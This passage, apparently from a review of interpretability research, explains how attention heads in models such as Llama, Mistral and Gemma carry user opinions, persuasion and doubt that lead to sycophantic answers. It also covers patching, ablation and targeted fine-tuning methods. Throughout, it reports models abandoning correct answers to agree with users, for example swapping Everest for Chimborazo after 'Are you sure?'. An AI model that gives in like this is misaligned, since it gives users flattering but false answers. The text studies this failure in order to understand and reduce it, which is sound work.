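They take the plain question and swap the letters attached to helium and hydrogen, leaving the answer texts in place, so helium is now (B) and hydrogen is (D). A model that reads the list correctly changes its answer from D to B, as it does when it gives in to the user, but here B is correct.

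The next step is to patch the final token's state from the plain run into this label-swapped run. If the model still answers B, the patched state had not yet encoded a letter, and the later layers looked up helium's new letter in the list. If it answers D, which now stands for hydrogen, the patched state already encoded the old letter.

In Llama, the patch has almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so before layer 17 the final token holds no letter that survives the rest of the run. Patching from the plain run into the opinion run starts to have an effect earlier, at around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, patching in the plain state doesn't make the model choose D from a relabelled list, but it does move the opinion run back towards D. The patch into the opinion run must be removing something that the opinion added at the final token before the model retrieved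 any letter.

Chen and colleagues call this early step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval, and they find the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Through the lens, sycophancy looks like a late shift in preference from one letter to another. The patching curves suggest that the opinion is in place first and then biases a retrieval step that the model also uses when nobody has stated an opinion. If so, an engineer might be able to remove the opinion's influence in the earlier layers without damaging the model's ability to answer.

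The opinion may first reach the final token before layer 12, and the sweep could miss this. If one head copies the opinion there at layer 8 and another copies it again at layer 13, a patch at layer 8 has no effect because the second head restores what the patch removed. The sweep finds only the depth from which later layers no longer restore the opinion's influence.

It also can't determine what the early signal contains. The signal could identify hydrogen as the user's choice, or it could indicate only that the user has expressed a view, with a later layer identifying which one. Patching between two opinion runs that name different wrong letters would help distinguish these possibilities, because both runs contain an opinion and only its content differs.

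Chen and colleagues always take the state from the plain run. The opposite patch would insert a state from layers 12 to 16 of an opinion run into a plain prompt. If the model then answered B, the early signal would be sufficient on its own, because the plain prompt doesn't contain the user's sentence for later layers to attend to.

### Fixing the critical layer and choosing the questions

Chen and colleagues use the label-swap curve to identify the critical layer, because opinions cannot affect that curve. The critical layer is the last one at which the median normalised logit difference over all questions stays below 0.1. They number layers from zero, so they call Llama's last layer 31, while Wang and colleagues call it 32.

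| Model | Layers | Critical layer | Correct letter's probability there, by the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0–31 | 16 | 23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0–31 | 17 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0–41 | 27 | 21% |

The threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary, but changing it has little effect. Any value from 0.050 to 0.131 leaves the critical layer unchanged in all three models. A threshold of 0.2 would move the critical layer in at least one model, but only by one layer, because the median passes 0.66 within two layers of the critical layer in every model. Chen and colleagues also tried a rule without a threshold on the median, which takes the last layer at which no single question reaches half recovery. It gives the same layers, 16, 17 and 27.

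The relative depth varies more. Retrieval begins just past the middle of the network in Llama and Mistral but about two thirds of the way through in Gemma, so an engineer can't assume that a layer number, or even a relative depth, found in one model will apply to another.

The questions come from 15 subjects of the MMLU benchmark in science, medicine and engineering. Chen and colleagues left out questions with long prompts and subjects such as mathematics, where the model has to calculate in several steps. Of the remaining 2,476 questions, they kept those that the model answered correctly in the plain run, after the letter swaps and after the text swaps, and for which it switched to the user's answer for at least one wrong opinion.

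The two swap screens make the control valid. A model that had memorised "D" for this question would keep answering D after the swap, so the label-swapped run would show no change of letter to trace. The last screen ensures there is sycophancy to undo. When more than one wrong opinion works, Chen and colleagues use the one that wins by the largest margin.

This selection limits what the curves describe. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth. The layer results therefore come from about a third of the questions that Llama reliably answers, each paired with the wrong opinion that most affects its answer. They don't show what happens at layer 12 when the prompt contains a wrong opinion and Llama still answers correctly. In those cases, the opinion might not reach the final token, or it might reach it but be outweighed by the correct answer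 during retrieval.

### How the set-up can change the location

Patching results depend on choices that papers often mention only briefly. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated several known localisation experiments with different settings and compared the outcomes. None of the tasks involved sycophancy, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and every patch copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. The problems they found still apply to patching between plain and opinion runs.

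The choice of metric can affect which components patching detects. Zhang and Nanda returned to GPT-2 small and its sentence about John and Mary, where two attention heads work against the correct name. Patching detected both heads when they measured logit difference, but missed one when they measured the probability of the correct name. The altered prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so a head could lower it only slightly further. An opinion run can have the same problem, because a persuasive opinion may leave the correct letter with almost no probability. Sun and colleagues rank components by the change in the probability of the correct option, so their ranking may understate the effect of components that work against it.

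The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be located. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared patching the last token of the subject with patching its middle tokens, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching the last token had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when they measured logit difference.

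Wang and colleagues use a sycophancy rate, which is coarser than either. If a patch moves the gap from −3 to −0.1, the rate doesn't change, but a further move to +0.1 counts as a complete success. A rate is acceptable for checking whether an intervention works in practice, but a sweep over layers needs a measure that also detects partial effects.

How the second prompt is made matters just as much. Some earlier work made it by adding random noise to the vectors of important words. In GPT-2 XL, this produced a clear peak around layer 16 for factual recall, but the peak largely disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced the words with similar ones. They suspect the noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. In the John and Mary task, for example, the heads that normally attend to Mary divided their attention between the two names when the prompt contained noise.

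The studies of sycophancy avoid this problem because both of their prompts are ordinary text. But their results can still depend on which prompts are chosen, since patching traces only what differs between them. Patching found one of the three heads that write the correct name when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the sentence, and all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

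An opinion prompt is longer than a plain prompt, contains the words "I believe", and has one more mention of B. Joswin and colleagues made a tighter comparison, using hints from a physician and a first-year student that differ only in the job title. When they added the difference between the two states to the student's run, which turns its state into the physician's, accuracy fell towards the level seen with the physician.

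Sun and colleagues also tightened the comparison by keeping the persuasive passage but replacing its keywords, such as the name of a country, with anonymous stand-ins. Patching the attention layers' outputs from the anonymised run into the original run interrupted the persuasion, and patching the original outputs into the anonymised run restored some of it.

Sun and colleagues patched at the tokens of the answer options rather than at the final token. The strongest effects generally came several layers before the head that selects the answer, which is in layer 17 of Llama-3. The layers immediately before that head had much less effect. The persuasive passage had changed the representations of the options, and this change affected the final token only in later layers. Patching at the final token would therefore have placed the change in too late a layer.

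The option tokens can store an opinion only if it comes before them in the prompt, because these models process text from left to right. Sun and colleagues put the passage before the options, and Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the options, so the options can't contain any trace of it. A layer number measured at the final token may therefore not hold for prompts in a different order.

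Even a well-designed sweep of the residual stream doesn't show which layer produced an effect, because the state at layer 14, for example, includes everything that layers 0 to 13 added. To measure one layer's effect, the experimenter has to patch only what that layer adds. Single-layer effects are often small, so researchers may want to patch several neighbouring layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda did this with MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects. They therefore advise patching single layers first and treating the result for a group of layers as a joint effect, which may not come from any single layer.

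## Attention heads that carry a stated opinion

A wrong opinion affects the final token of Llama-3.1-8B from around layer 12. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on individual attention heads to find the components that carry the opinion to that token.

### From a layer to one head

At the final token $T$, the attention output of layer $l$ is the sum of what its heads write there. Patching head $k$ replaces one term of that sum:

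$$\tilde{a}_T^{l} = a_T^{l} - o_{\text{opinion}}^{l,k} + o_{\text{plain}}^{l,k}$$

Here $o_{\text{opinion}}^{l,k}$ is the vector that the head writes at the final token in the opinion run, and $o_{\text{plain}}^{l,k}$ is the corresponding vector in the plain run. The layer's other heads keep their outputs from the opinion run, while the MLP block and all later layers compute their outputs from the changed stream. If the gap between the logits of D and B moves back towards its value in the plain run, the head's original output helped cause the switch to B.

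The score is again the normalised logit difference. Llama has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a complete sweep covers 1,024 heads, and even an important head has a low score compared with those in the layer experiments. In a slightly reworded version of the experiment, the ten strongest heads before the critical layer had an average score of 0.116, meaning that each undid about 12% of the opinion's effect on average.

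### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues ran the sweep twice, patching from the plain run into the opinion run and into the label-swapped run, where the correct letter changes but nobody states an opinion. In the label-swapped run, the heads with large effects are mostly in layer 17 and later. In the opinion run, heads in those late layers also have large effects, but so do some heads several layers before the critical layer. They call the early ones opinion heads and the late ones answer retrieval heads, and chose the ten strongest in each group for further tests.

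The late heads' scores in the two conditions correlate at r = 0.85. The late heads that matter most when the user states an opinion are mostly those that matter most when the letters change, so they seem to have the same function in both cases. The correlation for the early heads is only 0.26.

That low figure is weak evidence by itself. The critical layer is defined as the point up to which patching the final token has almost no effect in the label-swapped run, so the early heads should all score near zero in that run, and the remaining variation may be mostly noise. Some early heads score well above zero in the opinion run, which is better evidence because it shows that what they write at the final token depends on the user's sentence and affects the answer.

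Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on each head's output at the final token. They pooled the vectors from both runs and kept the ten directions with the most variance. They then trained a four-way classifier on some of the questions to predict either the correct answer or the user's wrong answer, and tested it on the rest. They shuffled the labels to get a baseline for each probe.

The probes could predict the user's answer well from the opinion heads in the opinion run, but they did much worse at predicting the correct answer there, and they couldn't predict either answer well in the plain run. They could predict the correct answer from the answer retrieval heads in the plain run, and the user's answer from the same heads in the opinion run. The late answer retrieval heads thus encode whichever answer the model is about to give, while the early opinion heads mainly encode what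 the user said.

Even if the result for the correct answer is poor, the opinion heads may still carry a weak signal of it that the ten directions leave out. But the contrast between the groups is useful, because a late head that merely writes the answer can look like a sycophancy head. Its output predicts agreement with the user, and patching it changes the answer, but it would also write the answer when the model is correct. Any search that compares only sycophantic and correct answers is likely to pick up such heads.

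### Removing the opinion signal

When one head is patched, the others can still carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore patched the opinion heads cumulatively, starting with the one that had the largest individual effect. In Llama, patching four heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more changed little. The starting figure is 100% because of how they selected the questions, so the result measures how much of an existing effect the heads account for.

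They also ablated heads by setting their output to zero. Before ablation, Llama's accuracy on these questions was 100% in the plain run and 0% in the opinion run. Ablating a single head raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and never lowered accuracy in the plain run by more than 6 points. Llama therefore differs from the invented model with two interchangeable heads, where removing either one changed nothing.

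| Model | Sycophancy after cumulative patching | Largest gain under a wrong opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss without an opinion from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% with 4 heads | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% with 10 heads | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% with 10 heads, 13.1% with 20 | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal is spread over more heads. An engineer could still remove most of it, but would have to ablate more heads, and the small side effects of each ablation could add up.

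Patching and ablation rank the heads differently because they remove different things. Suppose a head writes the vector (2, 3) in the opinion run and (2, 0) in the plain run. The first coordinate helps the model keep track of the list of choices in both runs, and the second carries the user's answer. Patching turns (2, 3) into (2, 0), which removes only the user's answer. Ablation turns it into (0, 0), which also removes the coordinate that helps the model keep track of the choices.

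A head's patching score therefore measures how much of the opinion's effect passes through the head, but not what else the head does. Ablation measures the effect of removing the head's entire output, which is closer to what an engineer needs to know before switching it off.

For cumulative ablation, Chen and colleagues ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by the sum of accuracy under a wrong opinion and plain accuracy. Suppose ablating one head raises accuracy under a wrong opinion from 0% to 40% but lowers plain accuracy from 100% to 80%, for a total of 120. Ablating another raises accuracy under a wrong opinion to only 30% but leaves plain accuracy at 98%, for a total of 128. The second head ranks higher, even if the first carries more of the opinion. Ablating a small set of heads in this order removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely changed plain accuracy.

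Both procedures test whether the opinion heads are necessary. Chen and colleagues don't report the opposite patch, from the opinion run into the plain run, which would test whether the heads are sufficient as a group. The copied signal might not work without the user's sentence in the prompt, particularly if it only points to something in that sentence.

### Other ways of stating an opinion

All these results come from prompts in which the user names a letter. Heads that respond to the letter B in a certain sentence might have little to do with opinions in general, so Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with three other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' scores with the original ones.

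Chen and colleagues' first change was to remove the answer choices by using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model answers in its own words. To get a wrong opinion that the model might find plausible, they had it generate several candidate answers and took the highest-ranked one that didn't match the correct answer. Another language model then checked that the candidate was a sensible answer and not another name for the correct one. Because there were no answer letters to compare, they measured the gap between the logits of the two answers' first tokens. The early heads' scores correlated with the original ones at r = 0.85.

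In the next experiment, the user states the opinion in a second turn, rejecting the model's correct first answer and proposing another. The patch copies a head's output from the point just before the first answer to the point just before the second. The correlation was lower, at 0.73, which isn't surprising because the two points differ in more than the opinion. The longer prompt also contains the model's first answer, which some heads may pick up.

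In the last test, the user describes the answer without using any of its words. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the descriptions, which had a median length of ten words. A program checked them for any content word or letter shared with the answer. The correlation was 0.86.

In each of the three comparisons, eight of the ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the original test. This overlap is easier to interpret than the correlations, which a few strong heads can dominate when most heads score near zero. Llama has 544 heads up to the critical layer, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. Chen and colleagues found similar agreement across the three formats in Mistral and Gemma. When the user expresses only doubt, Llama's overlap falls to four heads, so the shared heads are not simply those that respond to any disagreement.

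A shared head might still have a somewhat different function in each format. The sweep shows that its output matters, and the descriptions show that it works without a shared word, but neither shows what the output represents.

### Copying a word or pointing to an answer

The original prompt makes copying a serious alternative explanation. The user's sentence and the model's half-finished reply begin with the same words, and the next token in the user's sentence is B. Many language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Such a head could produce B without responding to anyone's belief.

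Chen and colleagues tested every head for induction with random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raise that token's logit. They counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both measures. Seven heads in Llama qualified, and none was among the ten opinion heads. In Mistral and Gemma, they examined twenty opinion heads each. Five in Mistral and three in Gemma attended to the right token often enough, but none raised the token's logit enough to qualify.

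A head can fail the copying test even if it copies the user's letter, as long as the copy is in a form that later layers have to convert. The test measures what a head adds directly to a token's logit, but opinion heads act before the answer is readable in the logits. The descriptions are better evidence against simple copying because they contain neither the letter nor the words of the answer.

The opinion heads may write the content of the answer, such as the meaning of "hydrogen", in a form that later layers convert into output. Or they may write a pointer, something like "the answer the user named", which later heads use to find the answer in the prompt.

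To distinguish these, Chen and colleagues moved head outputs between unrelated TriviaQA questions. Suppose one user wrongly claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and another wrongly claims that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Emma*. The researchers copy a head's output from the Sydney run into the Brontë run and measure whether the model becomes more likely to say "Sydney". It should if the head carries the content of the answer, but not if the head carries only a pointer, because the second prompt doesn't mention Sydney.

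Copying the output of an answer retrieval head made the other question's wrong answer much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth as large an effect on that answer's log-probability. The effect was also much smaller for opinion heads than for answer retrieval heads in Mistral and Gemma. Opinion heads are probably not just weaker overall, because the ten strongest heads in each group in Llama had almost the same average score, about 0.12, when Chen and colleagues patched within the same multiple-choice question.

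They conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a pointer. The result fits that account, but it also fits a version of the content account in which an opinion head writes something about hydrogen and later heads search the prompt for a choice that matches it. If that output were moved into a prompt about novelists, the later heads would find no match and the answer would hardly change. The remaining fifth of the effect could also mean that the heads carry some content along with a pointer.

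A more precise test would move the signal between two questions that list the same choices in a different order. If the head points to the second choice, the model should pick whatever is second in the new list. If it carries information about hydrogen, the model should pick hydrogen wherever it appears. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities either, because the letter B, the second position and the content of the second choice all coincide within a single prompt.

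### The heads that persuasion redirects

Sun and colleagues examine the later step in more detail in their study of persuasion. Their appeals are longer than the sentence in Chen and colleagues' prompts, but they also contain a stated opinion. The user argues for the answer they believe and expects the model to agree. In one appeal, the user praises Columbus as a navigator when the correct answer is Magellan. A system message tells the model to put factual accuracy before agreement with the user.

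Each of 489 factual questions comes with nine appeals for the same wrong choice: three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. When a model first answered correctly, the appeals led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B, 47% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for Qwen3-4B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B.

For the patching sweep, Sun and colleagues kept questions that all four models could answer correctly and appeals that made the model choose the advocated answer by a clear margin. In Llama, this left 277 appeals on 64 questions. They then replaced each head's output at the final token with its output from the run without an appeal and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased. They call the heads with the largest increases decision heads.

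| Model | Strongest head | Gain from patching its output | Gain from patching only its attention | Gain from the next strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 points | 42.1 points | 12.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 points | 56.9 points | 12.5 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 points | 27.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 points | 28.2 points | 28.4 points |

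In three models, one head has by far the largest effect. In Qwen, two heads in the same layer share the effect. Patching both restored 79.7 points, while their separate effects add up to about 64. Scores for single heads can therefore understate the combined effect of a pair.

The attention column shows the effect of restoring only the weights that determine how much each head attends to each token. Sun and colleagues left the information at those tokens as it was in the persuaded run, and still recovered about 70% to 90% of the effect of patching the whole output. The heads attend mostly to the end of each choice's text, and persuasion shifts their attention to a different choice, which they then copy.

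Sun and colleagues also found a single direction at the choices' tokens that controls much of this attention. They removed it from the information that determines where a decision head attends, then added it back at one of the four choices at a time. With a strong boost, Llama picked the boosted choice 56% of the time and Qwen 90%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Random directions had no effect.

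Decision heads closely resemble answer retrieval heads. Both act at the final token and encode whichever answer the model gives, whether or not the user states an opinion. Llama's decision head is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. They describe their late heads as consistent with the earlier finding about decision heads.

An experiment without any persuasion strengthens the match. Sun and colleagues used questions from the BBQ benchmark, where a short text leaves the answer open and a longer version supplies the missing evidence. They copied each head's output from the run with the evidence into the run without it. In Llama, copying the decision head's output had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads and led the model to the supported answer on 44.6% of the questions. Gemma's head did so on 47.4% and OLMo's, which ranked second among that model's heads,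 on 40.4%. Qwen's two heads ranked first and third but changed only 6.0% and 1.4% of the answers, because the model was strongly biased toward saying that the answer was unknown.

This is similar to what the label-swap control showed. The same late heads carry a change of answer when the change is correct, so they aren't specific to sycophancy or persuasion. But the heads in the two studies have been matched only by function and depth. The two teams studied different versions of Llama, and neither ran the other's test or compared the heads one by one. Sun and colleagues also find the effect more concentrated in a single head, but they measure probability rather than a logit difference, so the sizes are hard to compare.

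Their sweep may also include opinion heads that they labeled as something else. Three of Llama's ten strongest heads are in layers 14 and 15, and each restored between 6 and 9 points. These layers are in the range where Chen and colleagues see the opinion take effect before retrieval. Sun and colleagues classify two of the three as auxiliary decision heads, based on their position in the middle layers and the size of their effects. A label-swap test would show whether these heads carry the appeal or help to select the answer.

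The two studies differ on how the user's view reaches the retrieval step. An attention head compares a query, computed from the final token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and attends most where they match best. Opinion heads write at the final token, so they can redirect a later head by changing its query. Sun and colleagues instead find that the main change is in the keys, which depend on what earlier heads wrote at the tokens of the choices.

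Chen and colleagues criticise that upstream evidence for being no more specific than a band of layers. But Sun and colleagues also identify eight heads in each model that attend to the appeal and change the answer when patched at the choices' tokens. They copied all eight heads' outputs from the original appeal into the anonymised one, which reproduced 72% of the difference between the two in Llama but only 12% in Gemma. Copying in the opposite direction gave 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. The eight heads are therefore an important part of this route, but other components also contribute.

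Chen and colleagues' sweep at the final token would miss these heads, and a sweep at the choices' tokens would miss opinion heads. A model may well use both routes. On Chen and colleagues' prompts, four heads at the final token account for most of the effect in Llama, so any other route plays a small part there. A long argument placed before the choices may act more through changes at the choices' tokens.

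The appeals work better when they name the answer, but they can work without naming it. When Sun and colleagues replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, Llama's rate of wrong answers fell from 47% to 34%. The same decision heads still had the largest effects in all four models. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for described opinions, although Sun and colleagues' finding concerns the later heads.

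### Which models and which opinions

The evidence for opinion heads comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on factual questions with a single stated opinion. It doesn't establish how many heads a much larger model would use, or whether the same heads would carry a political preference over a long conversation. The TriviaQA test extends the result beyond multiple choice, but each question still has one correct answer.

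*THESIS-MoE* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which replace the usual MLP block with several alternative blocks and use only some of them for each token. It compares runs with and without a stated belief and finds that the preference for the user's option builds up in the middle and late layers. It calls heads "transporter heads" if they both attend to the opinion and have a large estimated effect on the answer.

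The result suggests that particular heads carry opinions in models with this design too, but transporter heads may not be opinion heads. An answer retrieval head that attended to the letter in the user's sentence would also meet both conditions. Separating the two functions would require a label-swap test.

It is still unclear what the opinion heads do when the user is right. Every opinion in Chen and colleagues' tests was wrong, so ignoring the user always improved the answer. A model with these heads ablated might also ignore a user who corrects a real mistake. The small loss of accuracy in the plain run doesn't show whether this happens, because that run contains no opinions.

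In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) identified a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to other information in the prompt, including corrections from reliable sources. The weights that matter for sycophancy overlapped considerably with those that matter for responding to this other information.

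Larger models show a similar link in their behaviour. Shapira and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggested answers that differed from the models' initial ones. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. A model that resists users may therefore just be reluctant to change its answer at all.

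This makes it plausible that opinion heads also carry information from reliable sources, but doesn't show it, because the finding is about individual weights rather than attention heads. An experimenter could check by ablating the opinion heads in prompts where the model starts with a wrong answer and either the user or a textbook supplies the right one.

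## Attention heads that respond to doubt and social pressure

When a user asks only "Are you sure?", the prompt contains no wrong answer for opinion heads to point to, yet models still give in. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, looked for the attention heads behind this in chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. (They are a different team from Chen, Ying and colleagues, who found the opinion heads.)

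Their most detailed results come from Llama-2-13B. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model switched to a wrong answer on 1,941 of 2,393 questions, or 81%. In one exchange, it named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, at 8,848 metres. After the challenge, it apologised and said the highest was Chimborazo in Ecuador, at 6,310 metres.

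### Path patching on "Are you sure?"

Path patching, a method from *Interpretability in the Wild*, is activation patching restricted to the connection between two chosen components. Here the connection runs from one attention head to the model's output. For the Everest exchange, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on the conversation up to and including the user's challenge, and store the output of every head.
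2. Run it on a counterfactual conversation in which the user says "I do think that's right. Are you sure?", and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original conversation again. At the final token, replace the chosen head's output with the one from the counterfactual run, and hold every other head at its stored output from the original run. The MLP blocks compute their outputs afresh.
4. Compare how strongly the model favours "Apologies" over "Yes" as the start of its reply, with and without the patch.
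5. Repeat this for every head and average over many conversations.

In ordinary activation patching, later heads recompute their outputs after the patch, so the measured effect of a head includes its indirect effects through them. Path patching freezes those later heads, so it measures only the chosen head's direct effect on the output and its effect through the MLP blocks.

A head that detects the user's doubt and passes that information to a later head would therefore score close to zero. Opinion heads seem to work largely by redirecting later heads, so if similar heads exist for doubt, this ranking could easily miss them. Running path patching again with the high-scoring heads as the receivers, instead of the output, would address this.

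Chen, Huang and colleagues score step 4 by the apology's share of the two words' combined score, $F$, and rank heads by the relative change in that share, $s$:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{apology}}}{y_{\text{apology}} + y_{\text{yes}}} \qquad s = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{original}}}{F_{\text{original}}}$$

If the share falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the head scores −5%. The paper describes $y$ as logits, and for raw logits this measure is a little arbitrary. If the two logits are 20 and 18, adding 10 to both doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it lowers the share from 0.526 to 0.517, a change of −1.7%. Using probabilities instead of logits would avoid this problem.

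In Llama-2-13B, patching head 35 in layer 31 had the largest effect, lowering the share by 5.1%. Patching head 39 in layer 16 lowered it by 3.8%, and patching most heads barely changed it. The researchers used the 64 heads with the largest effects, about 4% of the total, for further tests. They chose that number because it worked well in a later training experiment, so it isn't an estimate of how many heads are involved.

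The score also measures how the reply begins, which is only part of sycophantic agreement. A model can apologise and still keep its answer. Mistral-7B admitted to a mistake after 95% of its correct answers but changed only 36% of them. A head that helps produce the word "Apologies" could rank highly even if it doesn't affect whether the model changes its answer from Everest to Chimborazo.

### Attention to the challenge, and ablation

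The 64 heads put 0.46 of their attention on the user's challenge and the special tokens after it, compared with 0.15 for the other heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues take this as some confirmation that the heads respond to the challenge. But the selection procedure makes this result likely anyway. The two conversations used for patching differ only in the challenge, so patching can pick out only heads whose output depends on it, and the most direct way for a head to depend on the challenge is to attend to it.

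How much a head's attention shifts can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that in Gemma-2-9B, head 12 in layer 26 shifts its attention more than any other head examined when a prompt asks for a sycophantic character, yet ablating it barely changes the output. Head 7 in layer 30 has the most specific effect on sycophantic replies, but it doesn't stand out on any of the paper's six measures, most of which are based on attention.

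Ablation is the better test. Chen, Huang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the counterfactual conversations, adding one head at a time in order of rank. Llama-2-13B's rate of apology fell from 100% to 18%. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44% according to the main text, or to 40% according to a figure caption. The model's accuracy before any challenge was 49%, so the ablation recovered between about half and three quarters of the accuracy lost after the challenge, while it removed over four fifths of the apologies. This difference is to be expected, because the ranking was based on apologies.

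In the counterfactual conversations the user says that the answer is right, so the average output of a head that tracks the user's verdict would represent approval. Putting this average into the original run may pass a signal of approval to later components as well as remove the doubt. An average over conversations in which the user gives no verdict would remove the doubt without adding approval.

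### Training only the located heads

The researchers then used a method called pinpoint tuning, in which they trained only the weights of the highest-ranked heads and froze the rest of the model. In Llama-2-13B, they trained 168 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in full fine-tuning. The training examples came from four question sets. In some examples, the model defends a correct answer after the challenge, and in others it admits that its answer was wrong, so the training doesn't simply reward stubbornness.

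The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each model kept after a challenge, and its percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems unrelated to sycophancy.

| Model | Answers kept: untrained | Full tuning | Pinpoint tuning | GSM8K: untrained | Full tuning | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 23.5 |
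| Llama-2-13B | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 43.4 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 42.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full tuning in these models, and it avoided most of the damage that full tuning did to the Llama and Mistral models' other abilities. That damage was sometimes severe. Full tuning cut Llama-2-70B's score on a set of programming problems from 37.8% to 8.9%, while pinpoint tuning lowered it to 36.6%. The Qwen models lost little arithmetic ability under either method.

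The share of answers kept covers only questions that the model first answers correctly, so it does not measure any loss of accuracy before the challenge. Full tuning lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy before the challenge from 49.0% to 34.3%. The model then kept most of its correct answers, but it had fewer of them, and its accuracy after the challenge was 32.1%, only slightly above the untuned model's 30.3%. With pinpoint tuning, the model scored 47.0% before the challenge and 47.6% after it.

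This is a strong practical result, but it's less clear that the choice of heads produced it. The two training recipes change different weights, but pinpoint tuning also ran for twice as many steps in most of the models, and for Llama 2 the paper's appendix lists twice the peak learning rate. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, is a more informative comparison. LoRA applied across the whole of Llama-2-13B kept GSM8K at 37.9%, above the pinpoint figure, while the model kept 79.7% of its correct answers. So a small enough change can preserve other abilities without first locating the right heads.

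The most important control is training on 64 heads chosen at random, which Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated five times on Llama-2-13B:

| Heads trained | Correct answers kept | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 49.0% | 30.3% |
| Top 8 | 37.5% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Top 16 | 69.0% | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Top 32 | 76.8% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Top 64 | 86.7% | 47.0% | 47.6% |
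| Random 64 (average) | 74.1% | 49.5% | 45.9% |

Training random heads produced about 81% of the improvement in answers kept, more than training the top 16 heads and nearly as much as training the top 32. The located heads still beat an equal number of random ones by almost 13 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between the random runs, so the ranking is informative. The paper concludes from this control that only correctly located heads give consistent improvement. The results also support another interpretation, that training almost any set of heads can fix most of the problem.

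### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a much stronger version of this for factual knowledge. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 652 facts that it could recall correctly, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In this example, they added random noise to the vectors of the university's name so that the model no longer answered "Spain", then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability of "Spain" returned.

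They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model answer "Sweden" instead. Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing located a fact, although they would be expected to if the fact were stored there. At layer 6, the method's usual target in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

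A ceiling effect can only partly explain these results. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

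Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Editing can therefore change the answer at a layer other than the one where tracing finds the information during a normal run. They conclude that a successful edit may provide no further evidence for a claim about location, though the claim may still be true.

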